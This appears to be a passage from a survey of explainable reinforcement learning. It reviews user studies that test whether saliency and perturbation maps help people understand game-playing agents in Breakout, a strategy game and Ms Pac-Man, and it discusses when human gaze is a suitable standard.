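Greydanus and colleagues tested understanding more directly, using the Breakout agents with hint pixels described earlier. One agent relied on the hints, while the other had to use the game itself. Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
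|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the game (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 of the 31 students also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information.

This is one of the better user tests because the researchers planted the cue and knew the correct answer. But every student saw the maps second, so some may have changed their answers because they had watched the agents twice or guessed that the maps were meant to change their minds. The paper reports no significance test. Even with the maps, 13 students did not choose the correct agent, although the cue was far simpler than most faults in a real agent.

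### Describing and predicting an agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues avoided the problem of order by assigning 124 people to four groups. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four objects to attack. One group saw perturbation maps, one saw bars that split each Q-value into six kinds of expected reward, one saw both, and one saw neither. The participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and then described how it worked.

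The researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. Their F statistics can be converted into the share of the variation in scores that each comparison explains:

| Comparison | F | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.369 | 0.005 | 12.4% |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | 6.454 | 0.0123 | 5.0% |
| Maps against no maps | 3.001 | 0.0858 | 2.4% |

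The effect of the maps was small and not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The maps may still have helped people notice particular things about the agent. Of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen maps.

The maps did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants complained that there was too much information, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A developer would most need an explanation when the agent makes a choice that seems counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, but every group did no better than guessing in these cases.

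Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall. This comparison is easy to understand but may mislead, because the network receives every pixel at once, while a person has to move their eyes to see details clearly.

A map explains only one moment, so in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined maps with strategy summaries, which show the agent's behaviour in a few selected situations. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) concluded from that study that maps did not adequately explain individual actions, and replaced them with reward bars like those of Anderson and colleagues.

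### Guessing an agent's goal

A more recent test was also discouraging. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four DQN agents to play Ms Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The agents' goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life quickly. One hundred people each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a game screen with an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had.

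| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With 400 answers for each kind of explanation, the result for SARFA is indistinguishable from guessing. For every goal, the most common answer with SARFA was wrong. People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 SARFA answers, and only 23.9% of these were correct.

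Towers and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the features that people consider important for a goal and those that networks use. The task may also have been unsuitable for these maps. An agent trying to survive and an agent trying to die may both depend on the position of the nearest ghost, so a faithful map could highlight the ghost for both without showing whether the agent is moving towards it or away from it. SARFA also explains a single action, while a goal becomes apparent over many. The verbal description had the same limitation and did only slightly better than guessing.

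The result therefore shows that people may draw confident but wrong conclusions from the maps, not that the maps were unfaithful. So asking people whether they understand a map is a poor way to evaluate it. Towers and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy, and report that two earlier studies with different explanations and tasks had similar results.

### Agreement and faithfulness

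An agent may succeed by using something that people ignore. As described earlier, some Pong agents estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. A person would normally watch the ball, so a faithful map of these agents would differ from human gaze, and the difference would point to the agents' weakness.

Suppose the Breakout agent in the four-region example depends on the score display as much as map B indicates. A method could agree better with human gaze by leaving the score out of its map, but the map would then be less faithful to the agent. Researchers who chose methods by their agreement with gaze would tend to choose those that hide such faults in agents.

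A change in how well the maps agree with human gaze is easier to interpret when the method stays the same. If the maps become more human-like during training, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, the change must come from the network. This change doesn't show that either the early or the late maps were accurate. Guo and colleagues recommended using disagreement with gaze to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game.

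### Where a human standard makes sense

Human judgement is most useful when people can see everything that matters, the task has one clearly correct action, and the agent is likely to choose it for the same reasons as a person. Chess puzzles largely meet these conditions. Human gaze can also be informative in a game like Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road and the best-trained agents play almost perfectly.

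Human gaze is a less suitable standard for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents had not learned to score. An expert's gaze shows what a competent player needs, but these agents may have used something else. Gaze is also a poor guide to agents that have memorised a fixed game, because they may not need the objects that people watch. For the simulated arm, eye tracking could help assess maps of the camera image, but there is no comparable record for a list of joint and muscle readings.

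User tests can cover more environments if the correct answer is known from how the researchers trained the agent. They could plant a cue in Pong, Seaquest and CoinRun, train some agents to rely on it, and ask people to identify those agents, giving different groups gradient maps, perturbation maps or no maps. If they matched the agents for skill and the cues for size, they could compare how much each kind of map helps in each game.
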